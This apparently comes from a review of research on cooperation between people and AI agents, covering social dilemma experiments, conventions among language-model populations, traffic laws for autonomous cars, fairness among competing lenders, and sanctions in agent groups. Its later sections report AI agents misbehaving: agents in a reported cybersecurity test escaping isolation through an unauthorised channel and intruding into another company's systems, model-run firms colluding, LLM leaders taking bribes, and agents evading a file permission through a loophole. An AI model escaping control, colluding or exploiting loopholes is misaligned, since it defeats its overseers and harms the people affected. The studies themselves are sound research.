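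The result still matters for the models, which predict that unconditional agents bring no benefit in a single prisoner's dilemma if people care only about points. Such agents didn't raise people's cooperation to the level seen with human partners. But people cooperated with fair agents even though defecting would have earned them more, so they weren't just maximising points. They seem to have been willing to give up points for some partners and not for others, and those partners didn't have to be human.

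### When the machine is one of a group

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no machine penalty. In their experiment, 236 people played a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens, and contributions to the pot grew by half. Some participants believed the bot was human, and others knew it was an AI.

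Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the bot had. The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.4 tokens. Mutzner and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player received. Five tokens is about an eighth of a typical contribution, so a modest penalty could have gone unnoticed. They chose the 5-token limit after registering their plan for the study.

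The bot's behaviour made no significant difference either, even though some bots gave everything in every round and others gave nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what any one member had done. In both conditions, they gave more after rounds in which the others had given more.

This can be true alongside the machine penalty. In Wang's game, a student who defected against a machine hurt only the machine. In the public goods game, a player who kept a token instead of contributing it gained 0.625 tokens, while the AI and the two other humans each lost 0.375. Players therefore could not be less generous to the machine without also being less generous to two people.

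An experiment in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) also supports this explanation. Two people and two bots were arranged in a ring, where each player could give up to ten tokens to the next. Before giving, players learned how generous the recipient had been to someone else. Some of the 2,192 participants knew which players were bots, while the rest thought everyone was human.

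People who knew about the bots gave about half a token less on average. Almost all of this reduction came from people whose recipient was a bot, who gave about two thirds of a token less. Those who gave to a human were about as generous as people who didn't know about the bots. The penalty thus appears only when people can direct it at a machine, which they can do in Wang's game but not in Mutzner's group game. Nobody has yet tested whether the penalty returns when players in Mutzner's game can see each member's contribution.

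The number of humans may matter too. Mutzner and colleagues cite earlier work that found a penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines. In their own study, every group had a human majority.

### Do people exploit agents that give way?

The model of chicken predicts that people will stop swerving if enough AIs swerve for them. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. Each of 1,997 people played 11 rounds against 20 bots, choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Players earned more by choosing the opposite of what most of the bots chose. The share of bots that cooperated rose from 10% to 90% over the game.

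Players who maximised their earnings would all have cooperated at first, when most bots defected, and all have defected by the end, when 90% of the bots cooperated. The participants' cooperation rate also fell, but only from about two thirds to 52%. Half of them shifted against the majority, as the theory predicts, 30% shifted with it, and 20% didn't change.

Confusion may explain some of this, because Verginer and colleagues disguised the structure of the game to see whether people would be guided by what others did. But the result still suggests that agents that give way won't displace human restraint as quickly or completely as the model predicts. Telling participants that their opponents were bots changed their beliefs about those opponents, but changed their choices by only about 1%. Here, too, people were responding to the behaviour of a large group rather than one partner.

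### Effects on how people treat each other

Models such as Guo's give each person one strategy for all partners. If people could instead use one strategy with AIs and another with humans, everyone in the stag hunt would hunt stag with an AI that always does so, because that earns 4 rather than 3. But cooperation among humans would still need 75% of them to cooperate, however many AIs there were. The agents can therefore affect how people treat each other only if people carry their behaviour over from one kind of partner to the other.

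Some behavior carries over from people's interactions with bots to their interactions with other people. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) ran two experiments with 4,171 participants in total. Each participant played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a programmed partner described as either a bot or a human. The partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Each participant then played ten more rounds with a real person.

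People cooperated less with a partner they thought was a bot, and afterwards they also cooperated less with the real person. Their odds of cooperating with that person were 52% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. Someone who would otherwise have cooperated 60% of the time would therefore have cooperated 42% of the time in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

The second figure is more reliable. In the first experiment, people who had just played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was also a bot. Their next partner had also been through the same conditions, so two people who had both learned to distrust a partner could reinforce each other's behaviour. Harrell and Traeger paired people at random in the second experiment, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. Participants also reported less empathy for a bot than for a human, which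 accounted for only part of the later fall in cooperation.

The programmed partner's strategy also affected how people treated the next person they played with, and whether they thought the programmed partner was a bot or a human made no detectable difference. People who had faced tit-for-tat or constant cooperation cooperated more with the next person than those whose partner had chosen at random. In the second experiment, this increase had disappeared by the fifth round after tit-for-tat and by the third after constant cooperation. The effect of constant defection took a few rounds to appear but then lasted until the end.

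So the models' assumption of a single strategy is partly right. People treat machines differently, but their dealings with machines still affect the rest of their behaviour. Even an agent that cooperates well may do harm, because knowing that their partner was a bot made people cooperate less with humans later, whatever the bot did.

AI agents may also influence cooperation without taking part in a game, by judging the people who do. If people help those with a good reputation, an AI that decides who deserves one could change how they treat each other. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 language models to evaluate more than 40,000 fictitious decisions in social dilemmas, then used an evolutionary model to study populations that adopt the language models' standards.

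### From ten rounds to the long run

The models describe the state a population eventually reaches, which may take a very long time. Fu and colleagues averaged each of their main simulations over four billion steps. The experiments lasted between ten and twenty rounds, and none set out to measure whether people copy those who earn more, the process that drives the models. Han and colleagues list the connection between short experiments and long-run models of mixed populations as an open question.

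The long-run result of an effect that lasts ten rounds can depend on how many humans already cooperate. In the stag hunt with one always-cooperating AI per human, cooperation spreads if more than half of the humans cooperate. If something lowers that share by ten percentage points, cooperation recovers from a starting level of 80% but dies out from 55%. Even a temporary effect, like the carry-over from tit-for-tat, could therefore change cooperation permanently if it arrived when the population was near the threshold. Short experiments can measure the size of such an effect, but not how close a real society is to the threshold.

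Experiments could be more useful for measuring what the models currently assume. An experimenter could show participants the choices and earnings of earlier players, some of them AIs, and record whom they copy. This would give separate estimates of K for human and AI role models. With one unconditional agent per human, raising K from 1 to 5 reduces long-run cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 58% to almost zero, so even a rough estimate would rule out many possible outcomes.

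## Conventions, norms and rules that differ for humans and AI

Shared rules save people from working out every encounter from scratch. They include conventions, norms and social laws, and a single road junction can have all three.

### One junction, several rules

Two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. This is the game of chicken again, with giving way in place of swerving. If local drivers always give way to a car on their right, each driver knows what the other will do, as with the traffic light, so neither gains by breaking the pattern. Always giving way to a car on the left would work just as well.

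A convention is a pattern like this, which people follow because others do, though other patterns would also work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts hold that conventions are "up to us" and not fixed by nature. David Lewis gave the best-known analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. He argued that people conform because they expect others to, and would have followed a different pattern if they had expected that one instead. He also required that nobody would want anyone else to deviate. Strictly, that excludes chicken, because the driver who waits would prefer that the other driver waited too. Later definitions, including the one used here, drop this requirement.

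Now suppose that traffic is queuing on the far side of the junction. A driver who moves forward anyway gains a few places and blocks the cars crossing her path. She gains whatever the other drivers do, so expecting them to hold back gives her no reason to do the same, but a norm can give her one. Mutzner and colleagues, following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, define a norm by people's expectations about what others do and about what others think people ought to do. Under such a norm, the driver holds back because she expects other drivers to hold back and to think that she should too.

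A social law is a restriction that a designer places on agents in advance so they can pursue their goals without obstructing each other. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) wrote one for robots moving around a grid, such as the aisles of a warehouse. The first robot to come within one step of a junction has priority, and if two arrive together, the one moving along a column goes first. The robots' programmers build the rule in, so the robots don't need expectations about each other.

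The same rule can be a convention, a norm and a social law at once. Many countries have written "give way to the right" into law, and drivers also blame people who ignore it. The distinction still matters for an AI driver, which can follow a convention just by predicting what other cars will do. A norm affects it only if people's disapproval changes what it does, and a social law affects it only if its maker builds the law in.

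### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether AI agents develop conventions of their own. They used the naming game, in which randomly paired agents try to pick the same name, here one of ten letters. Each group had 24 copies of one language model. An agent gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 if not. Agents could see their last five encounters, but they weren't told in the prompt that they belonged to a group.

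Whole groups came to use a single letter with all four models tested, and did so within about 15 rounds with three of them. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, which had no significant preference among the ten letters when the researchers tested agents individually.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, helps to explain this. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The bias appeared at the third choice. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents chose M 56% of the time at this point, which made later matches on M more likely, so its advantage grew.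 Testing agents individually, before they had any history, would not have revealed this bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then introduced agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. In experiments with people, it took about 25% of the group. Among the language models, it took from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. The Llama 3 groups had 48 members, so 2% is a single agent, although the Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory than the others. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it even when no such agents were introduced.

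Critics objected that nobody could tell these results apart from data leakage, because the models might have read about the naming game in training. They also called it trivial that an agent repeats a word that has worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters pointed to the group-level bias and the tipping points. The bias is the better answer, because reading about the naming game gives a model no reason to prefer M to Q.

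Later work shows that a group's size and shape also matter. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair.

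Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put simulated agents into networks and had them choose words with probabilities taken from four language models. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had far more connections than the rest, the median share needed to overturn a convention was:

- 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions
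- 16% if they held random positions
- 35% if they held the least-connected positions

Even when stubborn agents were placed at random, fewer were needed to overturn most models' preferred words in a network than in a population where everyone can meet everyone. For Phi-4, they had to make up 29% of a fully mixed population but only 13% of a network in which each agent had four neighbours. Llama was an exception, requiring 24% of the mixed population and 31% of the network. An attacker could place stubborn agents where many others would meet them, without tampering with any existing agent.

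### When people join the group

None of these groups included people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats such results as hypotheses about mixed groups, which researchers still have to test directly.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, ran a similar game with people and agents based on a Qwen model. In each of 40 rounds, 24 players in random pairs described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Agreement at the end, on a scale where 1 means identical descriptions, was:

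| Share of AI agents | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When only three players were agents, the agents tended to move towards the people's descriptions, but when there were 18 agents and six people, the people moved towards the agents' descriptions. Agreement was about equally strong in both cases, though the group with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with many used "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with 18 agents were also less satisfied with the description they ended up using.

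At the lower shares, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared at 75%. Chen and colleagues attribute the change partly to pressure to conform, because the agents' wording had become the group's.

Judging by the participant numbers, Chen and colleagues ran a single group of 24 at each share, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between groups. The dip in agreement at the middle shares also depends on which model the agents use. When the researchers repeated the 33.3% condition with a weaker Qwen model, which was less consistent from round to round, agreement rose to 0.73.

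### Do AI agents have norms?

A group can settle on the word "triangle" without anyone thinking that people ought to say it. Whether AI agents can have norms is therefore a separate question from whether they can form conventions, and researchers disagree about what would count as evidence of norms.

Anagnou and Salge propose to look only at behaviour. For them, a pattern is a norm if it passes three tests:

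- Behaviour becomes more alike across the group.
- Members keep the pattern going by rewarding or punishing each other, or did so in the past.
- Similar groups can settle on different patterns.

This account is much broader than Bicchieri's, because it doesn't require people to have beliefs about what others think they ought to do. It makes driving on the right a norm as well as a convention.

The naming game with 24 agents passes all three tests, though it passes the last only weakly because groups favoured certain letters. Groups so large that they always choose the same word fail the last test. On Lewis's account, that word could still be a convention in some of these groups, because agents would stick to the other word if everyone already used it, even though the group would never reach that alternative by itself.

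Anagnou and Salge's main criticism is of experiments that specify payoffs in the prompt, as the naming game did by telling agents to maximise their points. Researchers already knew that such payoffs produce conventions, so the experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason, but not which norms they would form without one. Real agents seldom have a score to maximise. An agent that buys supplies for a company may have instructions to get a good deal and a trained tendency to help the seller's agent, but no rule for weighing one against the other.

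Leaving out the payoffs doesn't fully answer the complaint. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), agents based on GPT-4o agreed on a name without any explicit reward. But agents with nothing to gain or lose may only be repeating words they have recently seen. In that case they aren't maintaining the pattern by rewarding or punishing each other, so the pattern fails the second test.

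Tests of conformity give better support to the view that models only reproduce human patterns. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who showed a model several invented participants all giving the same wrong answer. The model often dropped its own correct answer and gave theirs. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity. People maintained the pattern among themselves, and the model learned it from their writing. The model's conformity wasn't a norm, because the invented participants were lines of text that couldn't reward or punish anybody.

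However, a copied tendency could become part of a real norm. In a study by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more under social pressure, for instance when their vote was public or would count in a performance review. If agents could actually apply such pressure to each other, they might sustain the tendency themselves. Anagnou and Salge suggest testing this with agents that can reward and punish each other, and measuring what the agents do afterwards, because an agent might apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

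Mutzner and colleagues had people play a public goods game in groups that included an AI, then asked them how socially appropriate various contributions were, what they expected others to give, and what they thought others believed people ought to give. The answers did not differ detectably between participants who thought the AI was human and those who knew it was an AI. But the question about appropriateness did not distinguish between contributions by people and by AIs, so the answers to it can't show whether people held the AI to the same standard as themselves.

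### Designing rules in advance

A designer who controls the agents can set a norm in advance instead of waiting for one to form. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws as a middle ground between having a single programmer control every robot and having robots negotiate whenever they get in each other's way. Under a social law, each programmer gives up some options and can rely on the others to do the same.

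Which law works best depends on what the robots can sense. For robots that can't sense each other, Shoham and Tennenholtz propose that all of them follow one fixed loop through every square. They never collide, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need 9,999 steps to reach the square next to it. For robots that can sense others one square away, a better law adds a coarser grid of one-way streets on top of the original grid and uses the junction rule above, so the robots can take nearly the shortest route.

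Several laws may work equally well. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that restricts agents as little as possible while still letting them achieve their goals. This gives agents the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

The theory assumes that agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that following some of them may be irrational when different people design the agents. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might gain by programming it to jump the queue at junctions.

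### A lane for autonomous cars

Kraicer, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hybrid Traffic Laws for Mixed Flow of Human-Driven Vehicles*, apply social laws to roads that people share with autonomous cars. They simulated a two-lane road that narrows to one lane, with the left lane restricted to certain vehicles for the last 500 metres before it narrows. Reserving that lane for cars with several occupants would reduce delays, but human drivers could break the rule with little risk. Kraicer and colleagues therefore allow only buses and autonomous cars with enough passengers to use it. They assume that autonomous cars obey the rule but drive no better than a competent person.

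They based the traffic on a motorway in Tel Aviv and scaled it to three loads. At the lightest load, the average delay per passenger was 10.4 minutes with a bus-only lane and 21.4 minutes if every vehicle could use the lane. The delays in minutes under the new rules were:

| Autonomous cars allowed in the lane | 10% of cars autonomous | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.1 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 21.8 |
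| With two or more people | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| With three or more people | 8.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Variable minimum | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The variable rule raises or lowers the minimum number of people every minute, depending on how fast the lane is moving.

Traffic flows best when about a fifth of all vehicles may use the lane. If 10% of cars are autonomous, the lane can take them all. If half are, admitting all of them clogs the point where the lanes merge. Only 37% of cars carry two or more people, so requiring at least two people in each autonomous car then admits a little under a fifth of all cars. At each share of autonomous cars in the table, some fixed minimum did better than the variable rule, but every fixed minimum did badly at some share. The variable rule beat the bus lane at every share, and nobody had to choose a new minimum as autonomous cars became more common.

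The gains were proportionally smaller in heavier traffic. At the medium load, the variable rule cut the average delay from 87 minutes to 48 when 10% of cars were autonomous, and to 74 when 90% were. At the heaviest load, it cut the delay from 208 minutes to 162 with 10% autonomous cars and to 199 with 90%. Cars spent most of this delay waiting to enter the simulated road, so the figures are useful for comparing rules but not as forecasts.

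To see who gains and loses, Kraicer and colleagues measured the time vehicles lost on the road itself, in seconds:

| Load | Vehicle | No autonomous cars | 10% | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Human-driven | 143 | 58 | 107 | 137 |
| Light | Autonomous, one person | – | 39 | 83 | 132 |
| Light | Autonomous, five people | – | 36 | 49 | 70 |
| Medium | Human-driven | 193 | 182 | 204 | 220 |
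| Medium | Autonomous, one person | – | 132 | 160 | 211 |
| Medium | Autonomous, five people | – | 121 | 102 | 113 |

At the light load everyone gained, and people in full autonomous cars gained most. At the medium load, human drivers were delayed 11 seconds longer on the road when 30% of cars were autonomous. But the wait to enter the road, which was equal for all vehicles, became much shorter. The average total delay fell by more than 20 minutes, so human drivers still saved time overall.

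The benefits were much smaller in a model of a real motorway that narrows from five lanes to three. With 10% autonomous cars, the variable rule cut the average delay by 11%, compared with 88% on the simple road at the light load. When Kraicer and colleagues added a nearby intersection, having no restricted lane worked best.

### Should people and AI have different rules?

Tennenholtz and Madmon argue for hybrid social laws, which set different rules for humans and AI agents because their abilities differ. Speed limits, for instance, allow for human eyesight and reaction times, while connected cars can follow rules that change from minute to minute. People and AI agents may also respond differently to the same message. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a route-choice experiment in which the same warning moved the two groups in opposite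 directions. An authority that wanted to spread traffic across both roads might need to give each group a different message.

The lane simulation supports the narrower argument that autonomous cars get the lane because they obey its rules, not because they drive better. Requiring at least three people in every car would have cut the delay at the light load to 1.2 minutes, about as good as the best hybrid rules, if human drivers had obeyed the requirement.

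This makes the equal-treatment objection harder to dismiss. The law keeps out a human driver with three passengers because other human drivers would cheat. Its defenders can reply that her total delay still falls, which is a good reason to prefer the law to a bus lane, but not to exclude her if she can prove how many people are in her car. A rule that admitted any car with a reliable passenger count would be fairer and might work just as well.

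Enforcement is another difficulty. Kraicer and colleagues assume that cameras can tell the two kinds of car apart, perhaps by their number plates, but AI agents on the internet have no equivalent identifier. The assumption that autonomous cars obey may also fail, since an owner might be able to make a car report passengers who aren't there. In the die-roll experiments, many people were willing to let a machine cheat for them.

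Different rules for humans and AI also give each a reason to be classed as the other. A driver could register her car as autonomous and then drive it herself. Kraicer and colleagues want the lane to attract people to autonomous cars, but its advantage shrinks as more people switch. At the light load, a person alone in an autonomous car loses 32% less time on the road than a human driver when 10% of cars are autonomous, but only 4% less when 90% are. Online, an agent may gain by passing as human, because many people cooperate less with machines.

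Tying a rule to an ability partly answers all these objections. A car that can't receive a new passenger minimum every minute can't follow the variable rule, however it is registered. Separate rules for humans and AI make most sense where, as here, the rule relies on something only one of them can do.

### Fair lenders in an unfair market

Applying the same rule to everyone can also go wrong. Equal opportunity, a common fairness rule for lending software, requires a lender to approve the same share of people who would repay a loan in each group. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that a market can break this rule even when every lender complies.

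Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 20% of those in group B. For group A, each lender has enough data to train its own model, and the two models make independent mistakes. For group B, neither lender has enough data, so both buy the same model from an outside company.

| | Rejected by each lender | Rejected by both |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 4% |
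| Group B | 20% | 20% |

A reliable borrower from group A who is refused by one lender will probably get a loan from the other, while one from group B will get the same answer from both. As a result, 96% of reliable borrowers in group A can get a loan, compared with 80% in group B, although neither lender treats the groups differently. If each lender wrongly rejects a share β of reliable borrowers, the gap is β(1 − β), which is 16 percentage points here.

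A gap between the groups can also arise when the lenders don't share a model. Suppose everyone in group A can apply to both lenders, but half of group B can apply to only one. If the lenders' mistakes are independent, 12% of reliable borrowers in group B get no loan, compared with 4% in group A.

Making each lender fair can even make the market less fair. In another of Gradwohl and colleagues' examples, each of two lenders rejects 10% of reliable borrowers in one group and 20% in the other. The lenders reject the same people in the first group but only some of the same people in the second, so 10% of reliable borrowers in each group can't get a loan from either lender. The market as a whole is therefore fair, although each lender is unfair. If a regulator makes each lender reduce the 20% to 10%, fewer than 10% of reliable borrowers in the second group are rejected by both, while the first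 group's figure stays at 10%.

Gradwohl and colleagues tested this on records of about 890,000 loans, comparing borrowers with and without a mortgage because the data didn't include ethnicity or sex. When two lenders competed for the same borrowers and trained on 100,000 examples, adjusting each lender for fairness made the market less fair in 16% to 30% of runs. With 300 examples, it did so in more than three quarters. These percentages measure how often unfairness increased, although Tennenholtz and Madmon present them as the size of the unfairness. The increase can be small. In one run, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points.

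*Systemic Fairness* (2023) reports a more encouraging result. In its simulations, adding a second lender made the market fairer than either lender was alone. The two findings are compatible. If each lender wrongly rejects 10% of one group and 30% of another, the gap is 20 points with one lender. With two lenders that make independent mistakes, the gap falls to 8 points, because 1% of the first group and 9% of the second are wrongly rejected by both. Competition helps the disadvantaged group here because the second lender makes different mistakes from the first.

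In the example with the shared model, one lender could close the gap by using human loan officers for group B, if they were as accurate as the model and made independent mistakes. A regulator who audited the lenders one at a time would see no reason to ask for this, because each would pass. The regulator would need to compare both lenders' decisions on the same applicants to find the gap.

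## Institutions: who makes, monitors and enforces the rules

A regulator who finds a gap between two groups of borrowers needs the power to make the lenders close it. Such powers belong to an institution, a standing set of rules together with those who make, monitor and enforce them. The economist Douglass North distinguished an institution's formal rules from the informal norms and conventions that grow up around them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and disputes.

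*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on both, and begins with a case in which AI agents broke a formal rule and organised their behaviour by informal rules of their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were required to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed their own conventions and division of labour. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn more about the tests.

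### How a fine changes an equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. A fine of more than 1 for every defection therefore makes cooperation the best choice in every case. With a fine of 2, the game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Both players now cooperate and get 3 each, and nobody ever pays the fine.

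Most monitors miss some defections. If a monitor catches a defector with probability q, the expected fine is q × fine, and this has to exceed 1. A fine of 4 is enough if q is above 25%. Monitors also make mistakes in the other direction. If a cooperator gets a fine with probability f, the condition becomes

(q − f) × fine > 1.

If the monitor wrongly fines cooperators 10% of the time (f = 10%) and the fine is 4, it has to catch more than 35% of defectors to deter defection. Players who always cooperate still lose an average of 0.4 a round to mistaken fines.

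A larger fine can make up for weak detection, but only as far as the agent can pay. An agent that owns 2 can't lose more than 2, so the monitor would have to catch it more than half the time. Fines also work only if the agent responds to them. Werner's pricing algorithm, for example, would have kept to its fixed rule however much it was fined. In such cases the fine has to fall on the owner, who can replace the algorithm.

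### Do language models choose sanctions?

In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people playing a public goods game could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. By the end, almost everyone had chosen the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the same choice. Seven agents based on the same model played 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute, and contributions grew by 60% before the group shared them. In the group with sanctions, agents could also spend tokens from a separate budget of 20. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

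| | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% | near 0% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
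| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds, while the models' figures are averages over the whole game. Two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, played only one game each.

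The reasoning models (the o1 and o3 series) contributed less than the others, and most of them free-rode more. But o3-mini at medium effort always chose sanctions and never free-rode, though it mostly contributed a middling amount.

People mainly punished, while all the models mainly rewarded. This affects a group's total payoff because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed. GPT-4o got almost exactly that. By the same calculation, o3-mini at high effort lost about 10.6 tokens per agent per round to punishment. It finished below 40, the average payoff when nobody contributes or punishes, so an institution can raise contributions and still leave its members worse off.

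Punishment may also be less necessary among language models. People usually contribute less as a public goods game goes on, and punishment counteracts this decline. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Qwen 2.5 models' contributions stayed flat or rose, regardless of model size.

### When an AI has the power to punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of five in which a single agent, the manager, sees what each member has contributed and can punish or reward them.

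Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement gets defectors to cooperate. Without a manager, Grok 3 contributed something only 16% of the time, and with one it always did. However, members of the groups with a manager could also talk to each other, and those in the comparison groups could not. When groups could talk but had no manager, Grok contributed 95% of the time. Qwen Plus, which contributed nothing when it had neither talk nor a manager, reached 62% with talk alone and 56% to 76% with both. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from talking.

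When the manager's job came with a salary in the experiment, private deal-making spread to five of the six models, all except GPT-4o. Members voted on the manager every five rounds. Groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups did so in 8.3% of elections.

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested whether group members could pay a leader for leniency. They ran 4,320 games in which a leader could fine the other four players, with either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 playing every role. In Luna groups where the leader pursued only its own earnings and could issue fines but not take payments, members contributed on average about 7.5 of the 10 points each player had per round. Reasoning models therefore don't always free-ride, at least when someone can punish them.

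In other games, members could offer the leader a payment. The leader could take it and fine them anyway, but Luna leaders usually went easy on those who paid:

| What the leader was told to do | Average fine for free-riders who offered nothing | For free-riders who offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

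A member gained between 3 and 7 points by keeping all ten, depending on the version of the game. A fine of 7.7 exceeds that gain, but a fine of 1.8 and a payment of one point together do not. Allowing payments reduced the groups' earnings under all three kinds of leader.

The fines can't fully explain the cooperation, though. Leaders who put the group first fined those who offered nothing only 2.3 points. This was too little to make free-riding unprofitable, but these leaders' groups still earned the most.

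Haiku members almost never tried to pay their leader, but leaders in their groups often fined more than the extra cooperation was worth.

Baltaji and Varshney then made contributions, offers and fines public. This had mixed effects when all five players chose freely. When one player was a scripted free-rider who offered the leader a single point each round, publicity significantly reduced group earnings in five of six cases. Luna members could see that free-riding took only a small payment, and some started to offer payments too. The other players could see the corruption but had no power to remove the leader. Since contributions, offers and fines all became public at once, the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing other members free-ride from that of seeing the leader excuse them.

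### Written bans and enforced ones

Designers can also leave enforcement to a simple program that nobody can bribe. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose subtracting a sanction from an agent's payoff whenever it breaks a rule, so that complying becomes its best choice whatever it prefers. (The sanction still has to be larger than what the agent gains by breaking the rule, and that does depend on its preferences.)

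Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper, tested the idea on two firms that each decide how much of two goods to produce. Language models running such firms often divide the market, with each firm specialising in one good. The researchers compared no rule, a written ban in the prompt, and what they call a governance graph. The graph is a public file that lists the statuses a firm can have, from active through warned and fined to suspended, and what triggers each change. One program looks for signs of market division, and another applies the penalties. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%. Firms can also work their way back to good standing.

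| | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more when the ban was in place. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

The firms never fully adapted, however. A large enough fine should deter rational players entirely, but the program issued 427 fines in 90 runs. The profit figures include those fines, so they don't measure how much customers gained. The program also looked for concentration and specialisation, the same signs the researchers used to score collusion. A firm that learned to keep both low while still restricting output would escape the fine and get a good score. Firms under the governance graph also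 received a notice each round with their status and advice on recovering, so part of the effect may come from these reminders.

Written rules worked much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent had a confidential file and a task that an outside specialist could do best, but it needed approval to send the file outside. With no rule, the agent broke the restriction in 12% of runs. With a detailed written rule, it neither broke the restriction nor tried to in 384 runs. A program that checked each action against the file's original permission also prevented every violation, though the agent attempted violations in 51 runs. In 44 of those runs, it went on to finish the task properly.

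One likely reason for the difference is how much the agents had to give up to obey. Sending the file without permission was worth 10 and sending it with approval was worth 9, so they never had to give up more than 1. The firms in the market experiment had to give up ongoing profit. Their rule was also vaguer, because no single action amounts to dividing a market.

Enforcement depends on reliable records. A second program checked the file's current label instead of its original permission, and agents could change the label by converting the file. Of the runs designed to test this weakness, 23% ended in a violation. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for most of these violations, although nobody had told it to look for a loophole.

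### A better rule or a better model?

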